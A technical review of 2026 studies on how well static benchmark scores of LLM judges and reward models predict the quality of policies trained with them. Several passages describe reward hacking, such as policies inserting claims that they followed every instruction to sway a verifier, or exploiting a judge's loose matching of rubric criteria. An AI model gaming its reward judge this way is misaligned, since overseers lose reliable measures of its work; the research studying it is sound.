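The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that general scores rose, but not whether the policy became clearer, less repetitive or better on any other named principle. Each training prompt came with its own principle, which the judge saw and the policy did not. The policy could therefore learn only what the principles had in common, and their most frequent words concern clarity, accuracy and relevance. Training raised Qwen3-32B from 44.0 to 55.6 on Arena Hard v2 (mostly hard coding and mathematics questions), from 67.6 to 70.3 on WildBench (varied requests from real users)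 and from 9.38 to 9.50 on MT-Bench.

### When the lower-scoring judge trained the better policy

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B with a traditional reward model, fitted to preferences over similar prompts and responses. That policy scored 47.5 on Arena Hard v2, 67.4 on WildBench and 9.45 on MT-Bench, all lower than the policy trained with the principle-following judge. The gap on Arena Hard v2 is well outside the margins of error. Yet the principle-following judge had scored almost six points lower than the traditional reward model on PrincipleBench, a benchmark built by the judge's own makers.

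Two benchmarks that mostly test correctness ranked the judges in the right order. The principle-following judge scored 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench, against 78.5 and 68.9 for the traditional model. Wang and colleagues say they prioritized these benchmarks because the popular tests of policies also depend mainly on correctness. Here too, the benchmarks closest to the outcome predicted it best.

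The reversal is weaker evidence against criterion following than it seems, because a model can score high on PrincipleBench without reading the principle. The traditional reward model receives no principle and still scored 89.5. In most pairs, the response that fulfils the principle is probably also the better response overall, so a model that judges general quality well can pick it. Judging general quality seems to help less on RABench, where the three traditional reward models that Yu and colleagues tested scored only 63.0 to 71.4.

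Wang and colleagues scored a faster version of their judge on JudgeBench by giving it a principle for each category. For reasoning questions, they used "ethical compliance". The judge scored 74.5 on these questions with that principle and 69.4 with "accuracy of information", which is far closer to what the questions test. The difference may be partly chance. But if an irrelevant principle works at least as well as a relevant one, the judge is probably relying on something other than the principle's meaning, and a JudgeBench score doesn't measure criterion following.

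The faster version answers yes or no without first reasoning, and it had the highest PrincipleBench score, 91.6. Wang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which rose from 5.7 to 11.9 on Arena Hard v2, from 52.5 to 59.2 on WildBench and from 8.29 to 9.17 on MT-Bench. They attribute this policy's lower final scores to the judge's lack of reasoning. But the Llama model started far behind Qwen3-32B, and it gained more on two of the three tests. Since they trained a different policy with each judge, these runs can't show which judge is the better reward.

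### What else differed between the judges

Both experiments that compared a principle-following judge with a traditional one under GRPO changed several things at once. The traditional judges gave a number without reasoning first, and at least the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment lacked the written principle. Each principle-following judge also started from the same model as its policy, Qwen3-8B for RewardAnything and Qwen3-32B for Wang and colleagues, while the traditional judges came from Llama models.

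Malik and colleagues found that judges from a different lineage were much less useful for PPO training, even when they had higher benchmark scores. If the same effect applies here, it favoured the new judge both times. A fairer comparison would use the untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge, with the same safety principle. That model scored 71.3 on RABench, ten points below RewardAnything, so if training with it produced a worse policy, that would suggest the extra skill mattered.

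Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, change the judge's procedure instead of fitting a new reward model. Their judge receives a document explaining how to evaluate a response and a library of rubrics, checklists, reference answers and software tools. It opens only the items a case needs, records evidence for each criterion, and uses a fixed rule to convert the result into a score or a choice. Chen and colleagues tested it on reward benchmarks, then in best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and report that it consistently beat conventional judges.

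They attribute the improvement to how the judge selects and combines its resources, not just to having more text or tools. But they compiled the library partly from benchmark documentation, though they then removed task-specific rules. Knowing how benchmark builders usually define a good answer could raise the judge's static benchmark score without helping much on a developer's own task. The judge also scores single responses in one mode and chooses between several in another, so a benchmark result from one mode may not apply to rewards from the other.

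The judges in the main benchmark table of *OpenRubrics* are mostly not the ones in its training comparisons. It trained rival policies with Skywork and ArmoRM, which have no scores in that table, and trained none with several of the judges that do. The best overlap is on medical questions from HealthBench, where Rubric-RM scored 68.3 as a judge and the two 7-billion-parameter versions of a rival, RM-R1, scored 66.9 and 55.4. The policy started at 21.6 and reached 23.8 with Rubric-RM and 22.7 with RM-R1. The judge with the higher benchmark score therefore produced the better policy, but this is again a comparison of only two judges.

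### Better rubrics or a better judge

A policy can also improve because the criteria improve, with no change in the judge. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a question whose correct answer is "Canberra". One rubric includes the correct answer and two needless points of style. A wrong answer that meets both style points outscores a correct one that meets neither, even though the judge makes no mistakes.

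Their method keeps the judge fixed and revises the rubric one criterion at a time. A language model writes a response that meets the proposed criterion, then edits it to violate the criterion. It also writes the best response it can while ignoring the criterion, then edits that one to meet it. The criterion stays only if, in both pairs, another model prefers the response that meets it. The second comparison filters out needless criteria, because a good response that ignores one shouldn't improve when edited to meet it.

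Yang and colleagues tested whether comparing responses helps by adding a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asking a language model to identify the better rubric. The model was right 72 per cent of the time on RubricBench and 40 per cent on HealthBench when it read only the rubrics, and 84 and 91 per cent when it compared responses written to satisfy each rubric. The revised rubrics also led to better policies.

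They prove that this kind of comparison can rank rubrics in the same order as full training would, but only under the idealised assumption that training produces a policy that meets every criterion and otherwise changes as little as possible. This assumption excludes policies that merely persuade the judge that they have met the criteria, so the proof is about the value of rubrics and not of judges.

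In *AdvancedIF* and *OpenRubrics*, the researchers trained both a rubric writer and a judge. In *AdvancedIF*, fine-tuning raised the rubric writer's F1 from 0.639 to 0.790, measured against rubrics written by human experts. Some of the policy's improvement may have come from better rubrics, and the published results don't separate their effect from the judge's.

### From verdicts to a reward

The *AdvancedIF* verifier's F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.515 before fine-tuning to 0.656 after supervised training on about 5,000 prompts, then to 0.728 after reinforcement learning on about 14,000. The reward during reinforcement learning was the share of the verifier's verdicts that matched the human ones.

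But the policy's reward depends on all the verdicts together, because He and colleagues give 1 to a response that passes every criterion and 0 to any other. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria and the verifier is right 95 per cent of the time on each, with independent errors. A response that meets all eight gets its reward only 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸), while a response that breaks exactly one gets an undeserved reward about 3 per cent of the time. The rule makes undeserved rewards rare but withholds many deserved ones, and a verifier's F1 on single criteria doesn't directly measure either rate.

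This protection fails if one phrase can sway all the verdicts. In early runs, the policy learned to add sentences claiming that it had followed all the instructions, and the verifier accepted these claims. The verifier reads the whole rubric and the response in one prompt, so such a sentence can affect every verdict. He and colleagues report that they solved the problem by adding two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against responses that end mid-sentence.

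They also compared three reward rules. The all-or-nothing rule produced a policy that scored 58.1 on AdvancedIF, while a reward equal to the share of criteria met produced one that scored 53.6. A mixture of the two reportedly scored 55.7, but its three published category scores average 52.8, which would put it last. The benchmark counts only responses that meet every criterion, so the all-or-nothing rule had the advantage of matching it. Even so, the choice of rule made a difference of 4.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the whole training method. A static score for the verifier would have been the same under either rule.

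Wang and colleagues use a finer reward than a plain yes or no:

reward = log(probability of "yes") − log(probability of "no")

This gives different rewards to responses that would all get a "yes", so ties are rare and GRPO nearly always has a training signal. It also gives the most weight to the judge's confident verdicts. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.999 adds almost as much reward as raising it from 0.90 to 0.99. In their simulation of GRPO, responses with a probability above 0.99 had more than four times the influence of those between 0.1 and 0.9. A confident mistake can therefore do much more harm than an uncertain one, even though an accuracy benchmark counts them equally.

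### Evidence from the judge's makers

In all of these papers, the same people built the judge and trained the policy. They also chose the rival judges and the tests, and often had more reason to tune their own runs than the rivals'. Wang and colleagues, for instance, tried six combinations of learning rate and drift penalty for their policy. Such searches are normal, but the comparison is fair only if researchers tune the rival's run as carefully.

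The grader was often connected to the judge as well. Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything on consensus labels from several language models. RABench's labels were produced in much the same way, with GPT-4.1 as one of the four labellers. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policies on MT-Bench and preferred the one trained with RewardAnything. If RewardAnything had picked up GPT-4.1's preferences, training could have passed them to the policy and led GPT-4.1 to favour its answers. The change in refusals on XSTest is less vulnerable to this problem because the principle specified in advance what should change.

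*AdvancedIF* used different models as the grader and the verifier but gave them the same prompt, so wording that misled one could also have misled the other. The grader, with an F1 of 0.723 against human verdicts, was also no more reliable than the verifier. Grader error probably doesn't account for the whole 6.7-point gain, but a sample of human grades from before and after training would have been a much stronger check.

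Wang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using three graders that had no part in training their judge. For Arena Hard v2, they chose Gemini 2.5 Pro over GPT-4.1 because GPT-4.1 ranked seven OpenAI models at the top. They also turned off the benchmark's style correction after finding that it shifted scores by about eight points depending on which other models' results were stored on the computer. This made the scores reproducible, but they don't show how much of the policy's gain came from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

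Reported results can also change when other researchers check them. Yu and colleagues reported a score of 86.4 for RewardAnything on RM-Bench, the best in their table. Wang and colleagues point out that this figure averages over samples, whereas the benchmark averages over its four domains. The corrected score is 83.1, slightly below the 83.9 of a larger model in the same table. On PrincipleBench, RewardAnything scored only 73.5, partly because that benchmark has a stricter rule for side-by-side comparisons.

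Liu and colleagues took most of their baseline results from another paper. When they re-ran two of the models on InfoBench, a test of open-ended instructions, the starting model's score fell from 78.1 to 76.0 and RLCF's from 84.1 to 81.5. Rubric-RM's policy scored 83.0, which is below RLCF's published score but above its re-run score. DPO also uses the judge only before training begins, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested Rubric-RM as a reward for responses that change as the policy learns.

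Training a policy takes a lot of compute, which explains some of the missing comparisons. The main policy run by Wang and colleagues took 864 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. But several groups had already built the judges they would need for a much better test. Yu and colleagues made weaker versions of RewardAnything by removing parts of its design. Counting the original Qwen3-8B, they had eight judges built on one model, with RABench scores from 62.3 to 81.9, but they trained a policy with only the best one. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write and apply rubrics before and after fine-tuning, and its average score rose from 57.7 to 70.1, but they report no policy trained with the weaker version.

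He and colleagues trained policies with both the original verifier and the fine-tuned one. They report that the original was easier to exploit, but illustrate this with a single prompt and give no benchmark scores for the resulting policy. The prompt asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original verifier writes an invitation, counts its exclamation marks, and then keeps rewriting it until the text breaks off. The policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier writes one clean invitation, but uses ten exclamation marks, which exceeds the limit.

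## Experiments that change only the judge

Xie and colleagues (August 2026) measured static scores for five judges that apply written criteria, then trained the same policy with each judge on the same rubrics. The judge with the highest static score produced the worst of the five policies. Most earlier judges had been introduced without this comparison.

### Five judges and one policy

The questions came from RaR-Science, a dataset in which Gunjal and colleagues paired about 20,000 science questions with weighted rubrics. Each judge reads a question, a response and one criterion at a time. The judges differ in how they turn this text into a verdict.

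A *generative judge* is a language model that writes its verdict, here 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. A *probe* instead uses a small linear classifier, which reads the language model's internal activations at the end of the text and returns the probability that the response meets the criterion. Xie and colleagues trained only the classifiers, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct answers.

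Probes can recover a lot of information that a small model's written verdicts miss. With Qwen3-1.7B, macro-F1 was 0.443 for the written verdicts and 0.835 for the probe. The written verdicts were far too lenient. In 33.7 per cent of cases, the model marked a criterion as met when GPT-4o did not, compared with 6.7 per cent for the probe.

For the training test, Xie and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 questions, sampling four responses to each. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met, and only the judge differed between runs. After 800 updates, GPT-4o used each question's rubric to grade the policies' answers to 100 held-out questions. The intervals show how much each policy's score might vary with a different sample of questions.

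| Judge | Static macro-F1 | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

Training with each of the five judges more than doubled the policy's score. Among the probes, static scores rise steadily with model size, but policy scores peak at 1.7B and then fall.

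The Spearman correlation for the four probes follows from their ranks. From lowest to highest, their static ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the ranks of their policies are 2, 4, 3 and 1. The differences are −1, −2, 0 and 3, and their squares add up to 14, so

correlation = 1 − (6 × 14) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = −0.4

Four judges are far too few for a correlation of −0.4 to mean much. Of the 24 possible orders of four policies, 18 give a correlation at least that far from zero. Removing the 8B probe changes the correlation to +0.5. Adding the generative judge to the original four gives −0.5, and nearly half of all possible orders of five policies give a correlation at least that far from zero. The probes' static scores also span only seven points, which makes any real relationship hard to detect.

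The individual gaps are more informative. The policies from the 1.7B and 8B probes differ by 0.137, and both answered the same 100 questions, so that gap probably isn't due to chance in which questions the test included. Chance could explain most of the other gaps, such as the 1.7B probe's lead of only 0.049 over the generative judge.

The intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues trained one policy per judge, all with the same random seed, 42. A second run of each might put the five judges in a different order.

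### The probe in the table and the probe in training

Xie and colleagues also used different classifiers for the static test and the reward. For the static test, they trained each classifier on 2,000 responses to 1,000 questions. For the reward, they trained new classifiers, using 450 responses for training and 50 for choosing settings.

This probably made little difference to the 1.7B probe, which still scored 0.818 when they cut its training data to 250 questions, or 500 responses. They report no similar check for the 8B probe. A larger model has more activations, so its probe has more weights to fit to the same few labels and could overfit more. If the 8B probe used in training was less accurate than the 1.7B one, the apparent reversal would partly disappear.

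The static metric also measures a different output from the one used in training. Macro-F1 is computed from yes-or-no verdicts, so the researchers applied a cut-off to each probe's probabilities, while the reward uses the probabilities themselves. Macro-F1 therefore doesn't show how far apart a probe scores two responses that both pass.

The metric may also understate the generative judge's value for a related reason. If a lenient judge wrongly passes all four responses on a criterion, the static metric counts up to four errors, but GRPO removes their effect when it subtracts the group mean. This could explain why a judge with a macro-F1 of 0.609 trained a policy about as good as the one from the 4B probe, although Xie and colleagues didn't test this.

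GPT-4o supplied the labels for both fitting the probes and the static test, as well as the final grades. On a separate sample of 100 responses, GPT-5 agreed with GPT-4o at a macro-F1 of 0.853. The samples differ, but the 4B and 8B probes seem to agree with GPT-4o about as well as GPT-5 does. At that level of agreement, a static score a few points higher may reflect a closer match to GPT-4o's grading biases more than better judgement. But this can't easily explain why the 8B probe trained a worse policy, because GPT-4o also graded the policies, and any that had learned to fit its biases should have scored higher.

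Members of the research team also compared answers from the starting policy and the policy trained with the 1.7B probe, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy on 72 of 100 questions and the starting policy on 6. This is good evidence that training with the 1.7B probe worked, but they did not compare policies trained with different judges in this way.

The training settings may also have favoured one judge. Before the main comparison, Xie and colleagues tried several drift penalties, response lengths, checkpoints and amounts of probe data to find a stable set-up. If they ran those trials mainly with the 1.7B probe, the settings may suit it better than the other judges. The experiment also covers only one starting policy and one set of science rubrics, and Razin and colleagues showed that the best judge can change with the policy.

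### Were the rewards saturated?

Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly every response the maximum reward, which left GRPO little to learn from. For each of three of the five judges, they examined eight groups of four responses saved at update 800.

| Judge | Average reward | Typical spread within a group | Groups with every reward above 0.95 | GPT-4o's score for the policy |
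|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 | 0.506 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 | 0.594 |

By then, the 8B probe had clearly stopped being a useful judge of this policy, since it rated the sampled responses as almost perfect while GPT-4o gave the policy about half marks on the test questions. But a small spread in the rewards does not by itself explain poor training, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards. It does not remove their noise, so if the remaining differences between responses were mostly noise, the policy would have received full-strength updates in nearly arbitrary directions. Comparing the probe's ranking of the four responses in each group with GPT-4o's ranking could test this.

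Given the timing, saturation at update 800 could be a result of reward hacking rather than the reason the policy learned badly. Training is supposed to raise the reward, so a policy that has learned to exploit its judge will also end up with rewards near the maximum. One saved answer from the 8B probe's policy suggests this explanation. It repeats the label that introduces an assistant's turn in a conversation, and GPT-4o scored it at zero.

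Rewards from early in training could help separate the two explanations. The policy's earlier scores could also help, because a policy that improved for 400 updates and then collapsed would look the same at update 800 as one that never learned much.

The saturation data also don't cover the 4B probe, whose policy scored 0.055 below the 1.7B probe's. A wider spread of rewards doesn't always go with a better policy, either. The generative judge's rewards varied about three times as much within a group as the 1.7B probe's, but its policy scored slightly lower.

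Single criteria often saturate in rubric training, meaning that the judge gives every response in a group the same verdict. *RuACT* (2026) reports 122,768 cases in which a judge applied one criterion to a group of responses while Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions. Every response met the criterion in 35.7 per cent of cases, and none did in 25.2 per cent. In both situations the criterion doesn't affect which responses GRPO favours, even if it is given more weight. The criterion separated the responses in only about 39 per cent of cases, so the judge's accuracy matters most in those cases.

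### How much the choice of judge matters

Two other experiments changed the judge while keeping the rubrics fixed, and their results differ on how much the judge matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five judges. On the English part of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the starting policy scored 0.257 and the trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the score slightly more than training with the worst judge did. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. No judge gave the best results on every medical theme.

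The three judges in *QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies of nearly equal quality from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B.

| Judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The smallest judge produced the best policy on two of the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded all the policies, but the policy trained with Sonnet as judge came last or joint last on every test, so training with the same model that does the grading doesn't guarantee an advantage. As a training judge, Sonnet rewarded longer responses, and more of its policy's answers reached the length limit.

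*QUBRIC* concludes that how reliably a judge applies a given rubric matters more than its general capability. The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison includes no criterion-following scores for the three judges, so it can't show whether they were equally reliable. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics narrow the differences between judges of different sizes.

The short training run may have helped keep the policies close together. The main instruction-following run in *QUBRIC* lasts only 60 updates, and Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with large and small judges improve about equally at first and diverge later. The training data also contained only prompts on which the starting policy passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the rubric. This filter removed many of the cases in which every response would have received the same verdicts.

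### Thinking judges and answer-only judges

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports the largest recent experiment of this kind. The experiment compared judges that choose the better of two short stories without written criteria, so its results concern general judging accuracy and apply to criterion following only by analogy.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B as their reference evaluator on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel nearly 22,000 other pairs, on which they trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. An *answer-only* judge names the better story immediately, while a *thinking* judge writes out its reasoning first. At every size, the thinking judge agreed with the reference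 evaluator more often on stored pairs.

They then trained policies with *online DPO*. The current policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and an update makes the policy more likely to write stories like the winner. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and dropped the pair if the two verdicts canceled out. Unlike the DPO runs of Frick and colleagues, this method has the judge compare new stories throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

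Raychev and colleagues compared the two types of judge across eight combinations of policy and judge size. They saved stories every ten updates and turned the reference evaluator's comparisons into Elo ratings. The figures below are the answer-only policy's highest rating minus the thinking policy's.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
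| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge was less accurate, but it produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. The average gap was 126 points, so the reference evaluator would pick the answer-only policy's story about 67 per cent of the time.

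Saturated rewards can't explain this result, because online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two stories and ignores how close the choice was. The errors themselves must matter, or the pairs that each judge causes the training to drop. Raychev and colleagues show that a wrong choice changes the update by

β × gradient of the margin

Here the margin is how much more the policy favours the better story than the reference model does, and β controls how far the policy drifts from that model. The gradient differs from pair to pair in size and direction, so two judges that make the same number of errors can produce different policies.

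The count of seven out of eight overstates the amount of independent evidence because four of the settings use the same two 4B judges. The experiment therefore compares only five pairs of judges. Each setting also has only one training run, and the intervals cover uncertainty in the stored comparisons but not differences between runs.

Peak ratings are also sensitive to noise, since each is the highest of about 47 snapshots. In a related comparison, one policy's rating rose by 128 points in ten updates, about as much as the average gap between the two types of judge. Averaging each policy's five best snapshots reduces this problem and narrows the average gap to 107 points, but the answer-only judges still lead in the same seven settings.

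### What accuracy and size predicted

Large differences in accuracy did matter in these experiments. Training the 4B thinking judge raised its accuracy from about 60 to 83 per cent, and the peak rating of the policy trained with it rose from 542 to 803. The answer-only judge also became much more accurate, and its policy's peak rose from 476 to 961. A static test would have correctly favoured the trained judges over the untrained ones, as it did with the deliberately damaged judges in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

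Small differences in judge accuracy predicted policy quality less reliably. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4B thinking judge at seven points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3 per cent. Because the judge's size, format and training method were held fixed, this comparison has fewer confounding differences than the comparison between thinking and answer-only judges. However, it is much smaller, with only one policy per version, and its results are shown as a graph of fitted curves rather than exact ratings.

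Judge size had a clearer effect. With a 4B policy, the average of the five best ratings rose from 1467 with the 4B answer-only judge to 1513 with the 8B one and 1630 with the 14B one, so the policy still benefited from a judge more than three times its size. Larger thinking judges also tended to give better results, but less steadily, and the 8B judge (1488) did slightly better than the 14B one (1437). In a fit to all 16 runs, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking judges. The fit has six coefficients for only 16 runs, so it is less reliable for predicting other results than for describing these.

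The benefit of size seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues' finding that training with the 8B probe produced the worst policy. But Raychev and colleagues trained whole judges on tens of thousands of examples, while Xie and colleagues fitted a small classifier to 450 responses. A larger model may make a better judge only when the method for extracting its verdicts works equally well at every size.

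The drift setting, β, changed the results more than the type of judge did. With one answer-only judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from about 380 to 1122. All eight comparisons of thinking and answer-only judges used a β of 0.02, so the judges might rank differently at another value.

### Training method and evaluator

Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently. The answer-only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model the correct answer, and the thinking judges learned by GRPO, which rewards correct final choices without checking the reasoning. The GRPO reward included a bonus for choosing the same story in both orders, but the bonus only doubled the reward for every correct choice in a group, so GRPO's normalisation cancelled it.

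Before any training, the thinking 4B judge produced a better policy than the answer-only one, with a peak of 542 against 476. The answer-only judge took the lead only after each had gone through its own kind of training. This suggests that the training method matters and that thinking alone doesn't make a judge a bad reward.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Its reference evaluator preferred policies trained with reasoning judges, except when those judges had been trained by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges had been. The reference evaluators also differed. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a reasoning model, while Raychev and colleagues used an answer-only model, so in both cases the type of judge that resembled the evaluator did better.

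Raychev and colleagues checked their result with a second evaluator, the much larger Qwen3-235B, on 40 prompts from each of two settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges had 4 billion parameters and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. Overall, it preferred that policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 42 to 63), so this check doesn't show that either policy is better.

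The 42 wins under the second evaluator suggest that the answer-only judges' advantage is smaller than the original ratings imply. Gaps of 135 and 269 points correspond to win rates of about 69 and 83 per cent, or roughly 60 wins out of 80. Using the averages of the five best snapshots lowers the expected number only to about 58. The second evaluator used a different rubric and saw each pair in only one order, but 42 is well short of either figure. Part of the advantage probably comes from preferences the answer-only judges share with the original evaluator, which belongs to the same model family and was trained by the same method.

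The stories give another reason to doubt the ratings. When the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94 per cent of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. An evaluator that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect this repetition because it doesn't see the other stories.

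## Experiments that track judge errors during training

A policy's final score doesn't show when its judge's errors began to affect it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy separately with a weaker and a stronger judge, and had three other models regrade its answers on each criterion every 25 updates. The static scores did predict the outcome in this experiment, as the judge that agreed less with the three models before training produced the worse policy.

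The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. The four main runs differed only in the judge and the questions. The reference evaluator was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which used the same rubrics and grading prompt as the training judge. Any gap between the judge's reward and the panel's therefore comes from different verdicts on the same criteria.

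The researchers had seven candidate judges grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 questions in each subject, and compared every verdict with the panel's majority vote. They then chose GPT-4o mini as the weaker judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the stronger one.

### The exploitation rate

As training goes on, the judge credits the policy with meeting criteria that it didn't meet before. Some of these new credits reflect better answers, and others are mistakes. The *exploitation rate* is the share that are mistakes:

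exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

A credit is new if the judge marks the criterion as met in the policy's current answer but didn't do so 25 updates earlier. If the judge gives ten new credits of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40 per cent. A credit that only two panel models reject doesn't count as a mistake, so the measure is conservative.

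| Judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly marked as met | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Weaker, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Stronger, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Stronger, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |

The four runs rank in the same order by exploitation rate as by the share of criteria that each run's judge wrongly marked as met before training. This is some evidence for the value of a static test, though the same panel produced both measures.

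The exploitation rates are also far higher than the static error rates, even at the first measurement. In medicine, the weaker judge wrongly credited about 10 per cent of all criteria before training, but 39 per cent of its new credits at the first measurement were wrong. Much of this difference is probably a selection effect, because verdicts that change between two checkpoints include many borderline cases, where a judge is most likely to err. So a rate of 39 per cent, or the stronger judge's 15 to 21 per cent, doesn't by itself show that the policy was exploiting the judge.

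A rising rate is better evidence, but not conclusive either. A judge might give 60 sound and 40 mistaken new credits early in training, then 20 sound and 40 mistaken ones later, when the policy has learned most of what it can. The rate of mistaken credits rises from 40 to 67 per cent, although the number of mistakes stays the same.

The reward curves are more convincing. In the medical run with the weaker judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250, then fell to 0.36 by update 450, while the judge's own reward kept rising until almost the end of the run. According to the formula in *Rate or Fate?*, random errors at this judge's error rates would have slowed progress but not reversed it.

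HealthBench provides a check that doesn't depend on the panel. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and GPT-4.1 graded the two medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Update | Policy trained with the weaker judge | Policy trained with the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

After 50 updates the two policies were level, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves from 2022. The policy trained with the weaker judge improved overall, but it lost about a fifth of its gain after update 200. Mahmoud and colleagues report this loss as 25 per cent, but it is 19 per cent when calculated from their published scores. By the end, the policy trained with the stronger judge had gained about 60 per cent more than the one trained with the weaker judge.

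Larger policies showed the same pattern. With the weaker judge in medicine, the exploitation rate for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel, but a similar and growing share of their new credits was undeserved.

The size of the static gap that produced this difference depends on who supplies the labels. The two judges' agreement with the panel differed by 9 points in medicine and 16 in science. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, their macro-F1 scores differed by only 4 points in medicine (76.3 and 80.2) and 6 in science (74.5 and 80.1), a gap that a developer with human labels could easily have dismissed as minor. The stronger judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did.

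This is evidence that a static test can screen out a bad judge, but it comes from two judges and one run of each configuration. The seven candidates' agreement with the panel ranged from 61.9 to 92.6 per cent in medicine. Training with a few of the judges in between would have shown how low agreement can fall before training suffers, and whether a judge at 90 per cent is worse than one at 92.

### Three kinds of mistake

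Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the training judge gave a new credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the structure of each mistake without mentioning its subject, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

- In 36.0 per cent of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion. The criterion might require a recommendation and a warning, and the answer gave only the recommendation.
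- In 34.6 per cent, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a claim without the explanation that the criterion also required.
- In 29.4 per cent, the judge matched too loosely. It accepted a related concept in place of the right one, or an answer that was merely on the right topic.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The policy seems to have produced more of the cases that the judge already got wrong, rather than new kinds. If so, a static test could contain the relevant cases before training starts. But the categories are broad enough that a new tactic could fit into one of them unnoticed. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel whose verdicts defined the mistakes.

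Some errors of the first kind may be disagreements about how to interpret the instructions. The grading prompt told judges to require every part of a criterion, but made an exception for lists of examples introduced by words such as "including". A judge that applies the exception generously will accept partial answers that a stricter judge rejects.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

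Calculating the exploitation rate takes three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the *self-internalization gap*. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers when it sees only the question.
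3. Subtract the average log-probability per token that it gives them when it also sees the rubric.

The result is normally negative because the policy assigns these answers a higher probability when its input includes the rubric that shaped them. The result approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric.

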